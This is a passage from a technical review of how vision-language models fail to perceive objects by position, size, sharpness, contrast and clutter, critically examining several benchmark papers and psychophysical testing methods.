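The object scores are too low to support any conclusion about position. LLaVA-1.5's advantage at the edge is six extra correct answers in 10,000. A model that correctly names only about 2% of objects, wherever they appear, has a more general problem with the task, possibly because of how its wording is scored. The prompt was only "Identify the object in the image", and one of the targets was a "shiba dog", so a model that answered "a puppy" might have received no credit. The number of possible answers is also unclear, since the appendix lists ten objects and the conference version describes a task with 90 classes.

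The arrow results are better evidence. Guessing among eight directions gives 12.5% accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 barely beats that, but Ovis, InternVL, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 score well above it and gain between 5 and 9 points when the arrow is at the edge. This advantage is modest and far too small to indicate an absolute scotoma in the middle.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. LLaVA-1.5 gets 39.9% of arrows right across all positions in the main results, but no weighted average of 15.33% and 18.02%, the figures in the other table, can equal 39.9%. Presumably the two tables use different sets of images. Two unrelated models, Mono-InternVL and Llama 3.2 11B, also have the same accuracies to a tenth of a point in all eight columns of the main results, which looks like a copying error.

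Fan and colleagues also give each model a robustness score, based partly on consistency, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the model's performance across the variations. A high consistency score can mean that the model recognises the object everywhere or nowhere. Phi-3-Vision recognised 1.5% of objects across positions and still scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness. A tester looking for blind spots therefore needs the accuracy in each cell.

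Size had a larger effect than position. LLaVA's accuracy fell as the object shrank and reached its floor when the object filled 1/100 of the image, or a tenth of the width by a tenth of the height. Fan and colleagues liken this threshold to the limit of human visual acuity. They list only six sizes, with none between a fifth and a tenth of the image's width or between a tenth and a fifteenth, so the floor could begin at a somewhat larger or smaller size.

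To locate the fault, Fan and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors before and after the projector, the part of a vision-language model that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA-1.5, probe accuracy fell from 82.6% before the projector to 11.7% after it for arrow direction, and from 44.2% to 3.2% for objects. Accuracy on arrows also fell sharply in four other models, but hardly at all in Llama 3.2. In Qwen2-VL, whose encoder was trained together with its language model, accuracy stayed at 100% on arrows and rose from 44.6% to 65.9% on objects. Fan and colleagues conclude that the projector destroys visual information and that this is the main weakness.

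Their own results make that doubtful for LLaVA-1.5. After the projector, the arrow probe did no better than guessing. But the complete model, which receives the image only through the projector, got 39.9% of arrows right, and even its lower scores of 15% and 18% beat guessing. If the probe and the model were tested on comparable images, some of the information must have remained in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

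Fan and colleagues also tried retraining the model with more varied images, which helped only a little. Training it directly on position and direction tasks raised its scores on those tasks but didn't make it less sensitive to position. They infer that the problem is in the architecture, not the data. But they also suggest that their varied dataset was too small, and if so, a lack of data could still be the cause.

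### One picture among nine

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole picture as the test object. The team took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION, a large collection of web images, and placed each one with eight unrelated pictures in a 3 by 3 composite of 840 by 840 pixels. The model read the caption and had to answer whether any picture in the composite matched it. Each captioned picture appeared in all nine positions, which made 90,000 composites.

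With 10,000 images per cell, the standard error is at most half a point, so most of the differences are far too large to be chance. The table names the best and worst cells, assuming that the nine positions run row by row from the top left:

| Model | Best cell | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | top middle, 77.75% | centre and bottom left, both 65.87% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | top right, 76.24% | bottom left, 67.97% |
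| InternVL3 8B | top right, 86.96% | centre, 81.79% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | centre, 91.62% | bottom left, 86.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | bottom left, 84.15% | top middle, 80.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | top right, 71.64% | bottom middle, 68.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | top right, 82.58% | bottom right, 81.00% |

The pattern differs from model to model. The centre is the best position for Gemma 3n and the worst for InternVL3, and the bottom left is the best for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the worst for Qwen3-VL. An average over "middle" and "surroundings", as in *V2R-Bench*, would hide most of these differences. The map of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL is nearly flat, with variation not much greater than sampling noise.

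However, the design can't measure false alarms, because every composite contains the matching picture and "yes" is always the right answer. The maps therefore show only how often a model answers "yes" with the picture in each place. This also makes the averages hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy falls from 82.49% at 7 billion parameters to 70.12% at 72 billion, which could mean that the largest model recognises less or that it answers "yes" less often whether or not the picture is present. Position probably does matter, since each picture, caption and question is the same in all nine versions. But the task involves searching nine pictures and judging a caption, so low accuracy in one position could reflect poor search as easily as poor perception.

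Zhu and colleagues then tried to rule out causes one by one. In an occlusion test, they placed 20 of the pictures in all nine positions, cut each composite into 400 regions, whitened one region at a time and measured how much the model's answer shifted. The answers depended most on the matching picture wherever it lay. They take this as proof that perception doesn't vary with position. The test shows that the models use the right part of the image in every cell, but not that they use it equally well, which the differences in accuracy call into question.

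They also tested the encoder. They pasted 1,000 pictures one at a time onto a white background, in each of the nine places, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting visual features and the caption's embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It hardly changed with position, so they ruled out the encoder as the cause and looked for the fault in the language model.

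Zhu and colleagues attribute this effect to causal attention. In a language model, unlike in the vision encoder, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. Since the image enters as a sequence, the tokens for the top left corner can't draw on anything below them, while the last tokens can draw on the whole picture. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes a token's usefulness depend on its place in the sequence.

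The results didn't fit a rival explanation from other researchers' earlier work. In that explanation, the position code in many language models weakens the link between tokens that are far apart, so image tokens far from the question might count for less. But accuracy didn't follow the distance between the picture and the question, and changing the resolution, and with it the number of tokens, left the pattern for Qwen2.5-VL much the same.

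Causal attention may contribute, but it also fails to explain which cells are weak. If tokens benefit from the ones before them, accuracy should rise from the top of the image to the bottom, but LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen3-VL both do better at the top. A more direct test would feed the image tokens to the language model in reverse order and check whether the accuracy map turned upside down.

### CLIP: better in the centre or at the edge?

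Chew and colleagues tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs from the existing What'sUp dataset, in which a household object is on, under or beside a table or chair. They asked what was in the image and offered four answers: the object, the furniture, both together (the right answer) and a distractor. In 105 photographs, the object was on the furniture, close to the centre of the image. In the other 313, it was to the left or right of the furniture or under it, further from the centre.

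Every model did much worse on the off-centre photographs. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.0%. The smallest drop was 17.5 points, for OpenAI's own CLIP ViT-L/14, and the largest was 56 points, for a version of EVA-02. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 got only 10.5% of the off-centre photographs right, less than half the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have systematically preferred a wrong answer. In Chew and colleagues' example, a model names the chair but omits the pot beside it.

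But the photographs differ in more than the object's position, because its apparent size and surroundings change too. A pot on a chair also forms a compact group in the middle of the picture, and web captions may well mention such arrangements more often than a pot on the floor beside a chair. Chew and colleagues therefore built a second test, GRID, in which they pasted small, fixed-size pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell or in the outer ring of a grid.

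With size under control, the centre bias shrank dramatically:

| Model | Centre bias on What'sUp | Centre bias on GRID |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 points | 3.4 points |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 17.5 points | 4.5 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.2 points | 2.1 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.6 points | 3.8 points |

The GRID figures are for the smallest objects on a 7 by 7 grid, with 3,000 images at the centre and 3,000 in the outer ring. The standard error of each difference is about 1 point, so most of these small gaps are probably real. But of the four models, the one with the largest gap on What'sUp has the smallest on GRID. Most of the loss on What'sUp must come from something other than position alone, such as the changed relation between the objects or competition from the furniture, which GRID leaves out.

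Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, found nearly the opposite bias in CLIP. They divided each image into seven segments, apparently horizontal strips, kept one and covered the rest with a uniform colour. They moved the remaining strip to each of the seven positions and measured how often the model still picked the right caption. For five of the seven strips, Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, did best when the strip was at the beginning or end of the image, especially the beginning. SigLIP's bias was mainly towards the beginning.

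The models did better when Wu and Albreiki moved a strip to the top or bottom of the image. This bias does not simply copy the layout of the training photographs, which might have taught the models to favour the centre because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. When Wu and Albreiki left each strip in its original place and covered the others, the central strips were the most informative.

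They measured the bias with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions divided by the mean. CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses finer patches than ViT-B/32, varied less for all seven strips. They report that higher resolution also reduces the variation in five of seven cases, but their table shows a lower value in only four, some by a very small margin.

The strip experiment and GRID both used CLIP models and removed competing objects, so competition can't explain why one favours the edge and the other the centre. But a strip that spans the full width of the image always covers the middle columns, while GRID's outer ring includes the corners and the left and right sides. A strip is also a large slice of a scene, whereas the GRID objects are tiny. Nobody seems to have run both tests with matching content, so for now "centre bias" describes the particular test images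 as much as it describes CLIP.

### Where the bias comes from

Chew and colleagues blame pooling, the step that condenses all the visual tokens into one vector. In many CLIP models, an extra token called the class token collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the vector for the whole image. In their examples, the class token attends mainly to the table in the middle, while some patch tokens attend to a bottle and a wall socket near the edge. They also broke image vectors down into weighted lists of words. The word "dog" had a weight of 0.0335 when the dog was in the centre, but dropped out of the top of the list when the dog was near the edge.

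If pooling causes the centre bias, most vision-language models should avoid it, because they pass all the patch tokens to the language model rather than the pooled vector. That would fit the results for LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder but shows no advantage in the centre. A centre bias in CLIP's matching scores is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot built on the same encoder has one too. The bias matters more for image search and other systems that use the pooled vector directly.

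Wu and Albreiki suspect that training on image-caption pairs causes the bias. They found that a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs had an almost flat response across positions, while CLIP's ResNet-50 favoured the beginning and end. The two models also differ in architecture, since CLIP's version pools its final feature map with an attention layer, while the other averages it. But a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, also showed a stronger bias as part of CLIP than as an ImageNet classifier, which supports their explanation.

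For vision-language models, the evidence on whether the encoder causes position bias is contradictory. Zhu and colleagues found that similarity to the caption was stable across positions and concluded that the encoder was not the cause. In an appendix to *V2R-Bench*, however, Fan and colleagues show that linear probes on the encoder have position biases like those of the complete models. The two measures are not equivalent, because an encoder could keep the general subject of a picture close to its caption in every cell and still lose the details that a probe needs. Fan and colleagues also found a wide gap between projected visual features and text embeddings, which makes the similarity between them a crude measure. The encoder test used white backgrounds, without the eight competing pictures that were present when the models failed.

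Fan and colleagues also found some position bias in language models, using grids of text instead of images. Llama 3 8B named the animal word hidden in a grid 99.96% of the time but gave its coordinates correctly only 0.32% of the time.

The way language models recover an image's layout may add another source of error. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers on 50,000 images to predict each visual token's row and column at every layer. Position was readable early in the encoder but had largely disappeared by its last layers. It became readable again inside the language model, most clearly around layer 12 of LLaVA-7B and layer 7 of InternVL3.5-8B. The projector's output still marked the four corners strongly, and the language model seems to use them to work out where each row ends. The classifiers only measured position, so they can't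 show that content is lost, but the language model may process tokens near the corners differently from the rest.

To settle the dispute, someone would have to train the same probe on the images that produced the position map, using activations from before the projector, after it, and inside the language model. They would then have to find the first stage where the weak cells appear.

### Attempts at repair

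Chew and colleagues tried two repairs that need no retraining. In attention redistribution, they stop the class token from attending to itself in the final layer and share that attention among the patches. If $A_{0,j}$ is the class token's attention to patch $j$, and there are $N$ patches, the new value is

$$\tilde{A}_{0,j} = \frac{A_{0,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_{0,k}}$$

On What'sUp, this raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 8.9 points over four models, without lowering accuracy in the centre. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rose from 31.9% to 49.2%, but OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 rose only from 46.0% to 48.9%. On GRID, the average gain was 0.6 points, and the centre bias barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. The bias remained because the formula multiplies every patch's attention by the same factor. A central patch that had ten times as much attention as one at the edge still has ten times as much, although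 the class token now relies more on the image as a whole.

In the other repair, visual prompting, a separate detector finds the objects and the software draws red boxes around them. On What'sUp, this raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across the 17 models. The version of EVA-02 with the largest centre bias gained the most, 40 points, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32 lost 10.1 points, and average accuracy in the centre fell by about 7 points. On GRID, the boxes lowered off-centre accuracy from 22.1% to 19.8% and increased the centre bias from 3.45 to 4.80 points. The boxes may have hidden such tiny objects or distracted from them. The method also works only if the detector finds the objects that CLIP misses.

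Zhu and colleagues' repair, adaptive global context injection, is meant to make up for causal attention. It takes the average $\bar{g}$ of all the image tokens and adds some of it to each token $v_i$ before the language model receives them:

$$v_i' = v_i + \lambda(1 - w_i)\,\bar{g}$$

Here $w_i$ is the cosine similarity between the token and the average, so tokens that differ most from the rest of the image get the largest addition. $\lambda$ limits the size of the addition and was 0.3 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 0.5 for the other models. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on 10,000 examples to adapt it to the altered tokens.

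Average accuracy on the composites rose for every model. The gap between the best and worst cells narrowed for all but one:

| Model | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst cell | Errors in worst cell ÷ errors in best cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 89.32% → 97.13% | 4.87 → 1.46 points | 1.58 → 1.65 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 70.82% → 80.75% | 11.88 → 8.22 points | 1.53 → 1.55 |
| InternVL3 8B | 83.98% → 85.50% | 5.17 → 4.95 points | 1.40 → 1.41 |
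| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.47% → 78.44% | 8.27 → 5.69 points | 1.35 → 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.49% → 89.56% | 4.15 → 3.06 points | 1.26 → 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 81.96% → 83.12% | 1.58 → 1.76 points | 1.09 → 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70.12% → 86.11% | 3.24 → 1.06 points | 1.11 → 1.08 |

(Zhu and colleagues print an average of 87.44% for the repaired Qwen3-VL, but its nine cells average 78.44%.)

The last column of the table suggests that the repair did little to make errors depend less on position. LLaVA-v1.6 made about one and a half times as many errors in its worst cell as in its best, both before and after the repair. Errors fell by roughly the same proportion across the whole image, so the gap in percentage points also shrank. Since "yes" is always the right answer, a model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would produce the same result. Zhu and colleagues also report no results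 for models with the fine-tuning but without the added context, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The repair probably did more than shift the models towards answering "yes", because some scores also rose on tests with other right answers. Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved from 77.72% to 82.65% on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and Qwen3-VL from 38.42% to 45.45% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions. But on HallusionBench, which tests for answers that the image does not support, Gemma 3n fell from 66.04% to 63.04% and Qwen2.5-VL from 71.08% to 69.40%. The repair may be useful in general, but none of these tests measures performance by position.

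### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a position map of a frontier model released in 2026. The strongest model in *V2R-Bench* is OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, which recognised 31.5% of objects and 78.2% of arrows across positions. The comparison between the middle of the image and its surroundings does not include GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters but left the largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion, for future work.

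Some recent experiments measure related position effects but don't map where a model misses objects. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) showed seven models two objects side by side and recorded which they described first. The open models consistently described the left object first, even after fine-tuning on Arabic, which is read from right to left. This is a bias in the order of description rather than a blind spot, because a model that describes the right-hand object second has still detected it.

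*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how well five open models answer questions about what lies to the left, to the right, above or below. Qwen3-VL 8B was always right on simple artificial scenes, in all four directions, and was right 88% of the time on the What'sUp benchmark. With one set of shapes, Pixtral 12B scored 25% for "left", 57% for "right" and almost 70% for "above" and "below". Those figures could equally be explained by trouble with the word "left" or by a blind region.

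Mapping a commercial model on a 7 by 7 grid with 100 objects would take only 4,900 questions, plus the catch trials. But a strong model may recognise a large, clear object in every cell, and its map will then be flat even if some regions are weaker than others. The tester therefore has to make the object smaller or fainter in each cell until the model begins to fail, then compare the point of failure across cells.

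## Threshold experiments: size, sharpness, contrast and clutter

Psychophysics measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, and its methods can find the point at which even a strong model begins to fail. The tester varies one property of the stimulus, such as size or contrast, records how often the model succeeds at each level, and finds the level at which performance crosses an agreed success rate.

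A threshold experiment produces a threshold, such as a letter height in pixels, and a curve that shows how abruptly performance falls. Both depend on every step from the image file to the scored answer. A service that shrinks the image will move the threshold, and changing the wording of the question or the form of the answer can also move it, even if the model perceives no better or worse.

### The psychometric function

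Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve as the stimulus gets stronger. The formula for this curve is the psychometric function:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1 - g - l)\,F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the stimulus level, and $F(x)$ rises from 0, where the observer perceives nothing useful, to 1, where a stronger stimulus no longer helps. The guessing rate $g$ is the accuracy of an observer who sees nothing. The lapse rate $l$ is the error rate that remains however clear the stimulus is. People lapse when their attention wanders, and a model may lapse by garbling its answer.

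Suppose a model has to pick one of four answers and gets 2% wrong even on the easiest images. Then $g = 0.25$ and $l = 0.02$, so accuracy runs from 25% to 98%. The midpoint threshold is the stimulus level where $F(x) = 0.5$, and accuracy there is 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.615, or 61.5%. With eight possible answers and the same lapse rate, accuracy at the midpoint would be 55.3%.

A tester who ignores lapses can mistake them for poor sight. If a model garbles 30% of its answers even on the clearest images, its accuracy can't exceed 70%. A test that sets the threshold at 75% correct would find no threshold, even if the model can see very small objects.

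A common choice for $F$ is the Weibull function, $1 - e^{-(x/\alpha)^\beta}$, in which $\alpha$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) fits it to the answers of a network trained to compare the correlations shown in two charts. The network's thresholds were close to the human average at 75% correct, which is the midpoint of the curve when there are two possible answers and no lapses. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) reports a simulation in which larger rewards for right answers made the curve steeper and lapses rarer but left the threshold almost unchanged. This is a good reason to estimate threshold, steepness and lapse rate separately.

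Some of these curves measure how a picture is interpreted rather than whether it can be seen. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits one to the share of "rabbit" answers on pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit. The pictures are clearly visible, so the curve's midpoint marks the boundary between the two interpretations.

### Separating sharpness from size

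A small object in a photograph usually has few pixels, covers few patches and shares the image with many other things. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possible causes of failure. The models they tested date from 2023, so the scores are outdated, but the method is still useful.

The researchers first sorted the questions in two existing tests by the size of the object each question was about. All seven models did worse on smaller objects. BLIP-2's accuracy was lower for the smallest fifth of objects than for the largest fifth, by 16.71 points on GQA, a test about everyday scenes, and by 21.83 points on TextVQA. GPT-4V's gaps were 7.32 and 9.05 points. But the TextVQA images with the smallest targets also contained about twice as many other pieces of text as those with the largest (14.9 against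 7.6), so size alone might not explain the gap on that test.

Zhang and colleagues therefore made their own images, with numbers in black Arial on a white background, and tested five open models on them. To change sharpness without changing size, they shrank a picture of a number and enlarged it back to its original size. For example, a 300-pixel picture reduced to 50 pixels and restored to 300 is the same size as before but has a sixth of the detail along each side. They call the remaining detail the sampling rate and measure it by the font size at which the text was originally drawn.

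Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling rate from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, with 500 numbers each of three, five and seven digits. Scores rose steeply between 4 and 8, then levelled off at a rate of 8 for every model, good or bad, and for every length of number. The researchers also found text below that rate hard to read themselves, but they didn't test human readers formally.

When such different models share a threshold, the cause is probably the image. At a font size of 8, a digit is roughly 6 pixels tall, and with far fewer pixels a 5 and a 6 look nearly alike. If people can't read the number either, it is no longer visibly present, so a model that misses it does not have a blind spot.

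Zhang and colleagues varied size without changing sharpness by cropping the picture around a number drawn at font size 8 and enlarging the crop by factors of up to 5.5. The enlarged number contained no new detail, yet most models read it better, especially when it had many digits. LLaVA-1.5 improved only slightly. Qwen-VL-Chat read the small numbers about as well as the large ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on large amounts of synthetic text. It also accepted larger images than most of the other models, 448 pixels wide, which may be part of the explanation.

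The scoring gave partial credit for similar strings, so a model that read 123 as 124 earned two thirds of a point. Even a random guess usually earned some credit. The curves therefore don't show how often a model read the whole number correctly.

### Distractors, location and patch boundaries

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the target number in the centre with the label "a" and scattered up to nine other labelled numbers around it. Scores fell as the number of distractors increased. Qwen-VL-Chat stayed perfect at font size 12 but lost 10 points at font size 8, which suggests that clutter matters more when the target is already near the threshold. However, the model also had to find the right label, so some of the loss may come from matching numbers to labels.

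They also moved the target around the image, testing 100 three-digit numbers at each location. Most models had trouble on the right-hand side, and Fuyu-8B did badly along the top row. Qwen-VL-Chat was nearly perfect at most locations, but its best and worst locations differed by 58 points. The standard error at each location is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, where text tends to be near the centre and start on the left.

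As a number moved gradually across the patch boundaries, four of the five models surprisingly read it better when a vertical boundary cut through it than when it lay whole inside a single patch. The exception was Fuyu-8B, whose patches are 30 pixels wide rather than 14. Only LLaVA-1.5 clearly improved when a horizontal boundary cut the number. A horizontal boundary splits every digit and puts the two halves far apart in the sequence of visual tokens, while a vertical one splits at most one digit.

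Enlarging a number and cutting it with a vertical boundary both spread it over more tokens. This may be why both helped, even though neither adds detail.

### Size thresholds in models of 2026

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured size thresholds for seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their "eye exam", a model has to read a random five-character code on a small white label. The characters come from a set of 22, so a blind guess succeeds about once in five million tries and $g$ is practically zero. A red ring marks the label so that the model doesn't have to search for it.

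They drew the codes at ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on plain grey images of four sizes. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes exactly:

| Model and setting | 1024 px wide | 2048 px | 4096 px | 8000 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
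| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Sonnet's threshold seems to be almost three times worse on the largest image than on the smallest. But Claude's service shrinks the largest image to about 2,212 pixels across, so a 12-pixel letter is only 3.3 pixels tall when it reaches the model. Measured that way, Sonnet did no worse on the large image. (The smallest letters in the exam were 4 pixels tall, so the thresholds just above 4 are not precise.)

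A second comparison supports this explanation. Vohra and Xu also tested Claude under the limits its service applied to earlier models, which shrink each side of an image this size by a further factor of 1.74. If shrinking were the only cause, the threshold would rise by the same factor. On the largest image, it rose by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the 4096-pixel image, it rose by a factor of only about 1.55 for both models, so shrinking does not fully explain the threshold.

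Qwen's threshold rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller images, even though its host did not resize them. Something in the model itself must have made the same letters harder to read in a larger image, perhaps the much greater number of tokens. This rise is the best evidence in the table of a perceptual weakness.

OpenAI's default setting keeps large images at full size but rejects the largest ones with an error message. A tester who scored these rejections as wrong answers would be measuring the size limit instead of the model's vision. The models also misread some large text at this setting, so a curve that rises to 100% didn't fit three of the results. A lapse rate handles such cases by letting the curve level off below 100%.

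The thresholds above apply to whole images. A tester would need 9,800 images to measure a separate threshold for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, testing each cell with 20 codes at each of ten heights.

### From printed codes to real photographs

Vohra and Xu then asked whether the thresholds predict failures on photographs. They collected 601 multiple-choice questions about small details and sent each photograph either whole or as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles. The tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points.

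They also tried a rule based on the eye exam, which used tiles only if a detail 16 pixels tall would become unreadable after the service shrank the photograph. For Claude and Gemini, this rule left at least 96% of the photographs whole and missed nearly all of the gain from tiles. In one of the three sets of questions, the median target was 36 pixels on its shorter side, well above the thresholds for text, and tiles still raised scores by 8 to 18 points. A model that can read an isolated code at a certain size may need a much larger object to answer a question about a busy scene.

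Shrinking explains only part of the benefit of tiling. Claude received about half of the photographs at full size, and tiling still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on those. Vohra and Xu suspect that tiling also helps because a small object fills more of each image the model receives.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, tested that idea more directly. They gave a model a photograph reduced to 1/17 of its original pixel count, then showed it the relevant region again in different versions. In one example, a purple object was already visible in the reduced photograph, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B couldn't name the colour when it received the region again at the same scale. It succeeded when the researchers enlarged the same pixels eightfold along each side, which added no detail and only spread the region over more tokens.

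They apply this procedure to 567 failures that zooming repaired in three models. To rule out the possibility that any second look would have helped, they count a second look as the remedy only if the same operation on a random region of equal size does not also fix the answer. The results from old and new models both suggest that a size threshold can depend on how many tokens an object gets as well as on how many pixels it has.

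The form of the answer also affected what the models did when they couldn't see a detail. Each of the seven models rarely claimed to have read printed codes that were far too small. In 98% of these cases, Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence that the code was unreadable. On the photographs, Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them. The two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and the two Claude models in 5% to 9%. Vohra and Xu think multiple choice encourages confident wrong answers because it always offers a plausible guess. A tester who used only the printed codes would have expected the Gemini models to report when they couldn't see a detail.

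### Contrast

People can see medium-sized stripes at lower contrast than very broad or very fine ones. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which plots 1 divided by the threshold contrast against the fineness of the pattern. They measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. Human sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

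Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured the same curve for vision-language models. They made grey 256 by 256 pixel images of random noise, filtered so that the pattern in each was roughly uniform in fineness, and varied the contrast from 0 to 0.8 in 160 steps. They asked the models whether each image contained a pattern. The threshold was the contrast at which a Weibull curve fitted to the answers reached 50% "yes".

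None of the eight open models matched the human curve in both shape and level. Qwen2.5-VL 3B and InternVL2.5 8B came closest in shape, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.84, but had the largest errors in level. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error in level, but its correlation was only 0.54. The models fell short mostly on broad patterns, and some were more sensitive than people to fine ones.

The comparison depends on an assumed viewing distance. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues treated 64 pixels as one degree, which is typical for a person at a modern display, but a model has no viewing distance. If they had chosen 32 pixels, every model's curve would have moved to half as many cycles per degree, and the correlations would have changed. They also varied contrast in steps of about 0.005, so the test couldn't reliably measure sensitivities above 200, which correspond to thresholds below the first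 step.

A more serious problem is that the fitted curve runs from 0% to 100%, so it can't account for guesses or lapses. Consider a model that answers "yes" to 40% of completely blank images. It reaches 50% "yes" answers when it detects the pattern only about 17% of the time ($F(x) = 0.1 / 0.6 \approx 0.17$). The method would therefore overestimate the sensitivity of a model biased toward answering "yes". The zero-contrast images could have served as catch trials to correct for this.

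This weakness also makes it hard to interpret the effect of wording. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked the question in 25 ways, with ten nouns, ten words for "visible" and five word orders. The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers when the wording changed, while LLaVA-1.5 was among the steadiest. The images were the same each time, so those changes can't reflect what was visible, but some wordings changed the question itself. An image of random noise arguably contains "a noise" but not "a design", so a sensible observer could answer the two questions differently.

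Despite these problems, the curves had some predictive value. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues took photographs of ten kinds of object and either removed detail or added noise at one spatial frequency, always changing the pixels by the same total amount. In the two InternVL3 models whose results they show, recognition fell most when the change was at the frequency to which the model was most sensitive. A bias towards "yes" can't easily explain that pattern, though two models from one family are a small sample.

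*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared production models' ratings of perceived contrast with human ratings. The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.14 for InternVL, on only seven data points. Anyone can see the patterns being rated, so the ratings don't locate a threshold.

### Teaching the model the test

In *VLM's Eye Examination*, Nam, Moon and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They fine-tuned each model on practice questions and checked that it had learned the task using new questions before measuring its vision.

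The check shows that a model's answers can be misleading before it is trained on the task. When asked whether two colours were the same, LLaVA 13B was right 96.48% of the time. When asked which of two samples contained a matching pair, it scored 32.39%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. A tester who had used only the second question might have concluded that the model could not compare colours. After training, it scored 99.65%.

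For the main colour test, Nam and colleagues compared pure red, green and blue with 50,000 colours from a colour wheel and recorded the probability that each model assigned to "yes, the same". Both models confused green with the widest range of other colours. Nam and colleagues traced this to the vision encoders and contrasted it with human vision, which is especially sensitive to green. But this sensitivity concerns how bright green light looks, which is different from the ability to tell two greens apart. Equal distances on a colour wheel also don't correspond to equal visible differences, so people might also confuse green with a wide range of colours on this test.

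In the shape test, the models compared a circle with ellipses and polygons. LLaVA 13B stopped calling an ellipse "the same" at an eccentricity of 0.32, and the 7B version at 0.40 (a circle has an eccentricity of 0). Both use the same vision encoder, so the difference must arise after the encoder. Nam and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked the two language models to compare numbers without any image. A shape threshold may therefore partly measure the language model's skill at comparison.

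Fine-tuning teaches a model the task, but the fine-tuned model is no longer the one people use, and the practice may also have improved its ability to tell colours apart. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) puts the instruction in the prompt instead, which leaves the models (Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini) unchanged. One prompt includes a rule for working out which way a symbol points, and the other omits it. The difference between the two scores measures how much a model depends on the explanation.

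### Crowding

A person may easily recognise a letter on its own but fail when other letters, called flankers, are close to it. This effect, called crowding, is strongest away from the centre of gaze. A tester can check a model for crowding by keeping the target the same size and moving the flankers closer.

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained convolutional networks on single objects, then tested them with flankers (other objects near the target). Accuracy fell as flankers moved closer or increased in number, and also depended on how similar they were to the target. It fell more in networks that pooled in their early layers, merging neighbouring values into one. Adding flankers to the training images did not help, which suggests that the problem came from the networks' design rather than a lack of examples.

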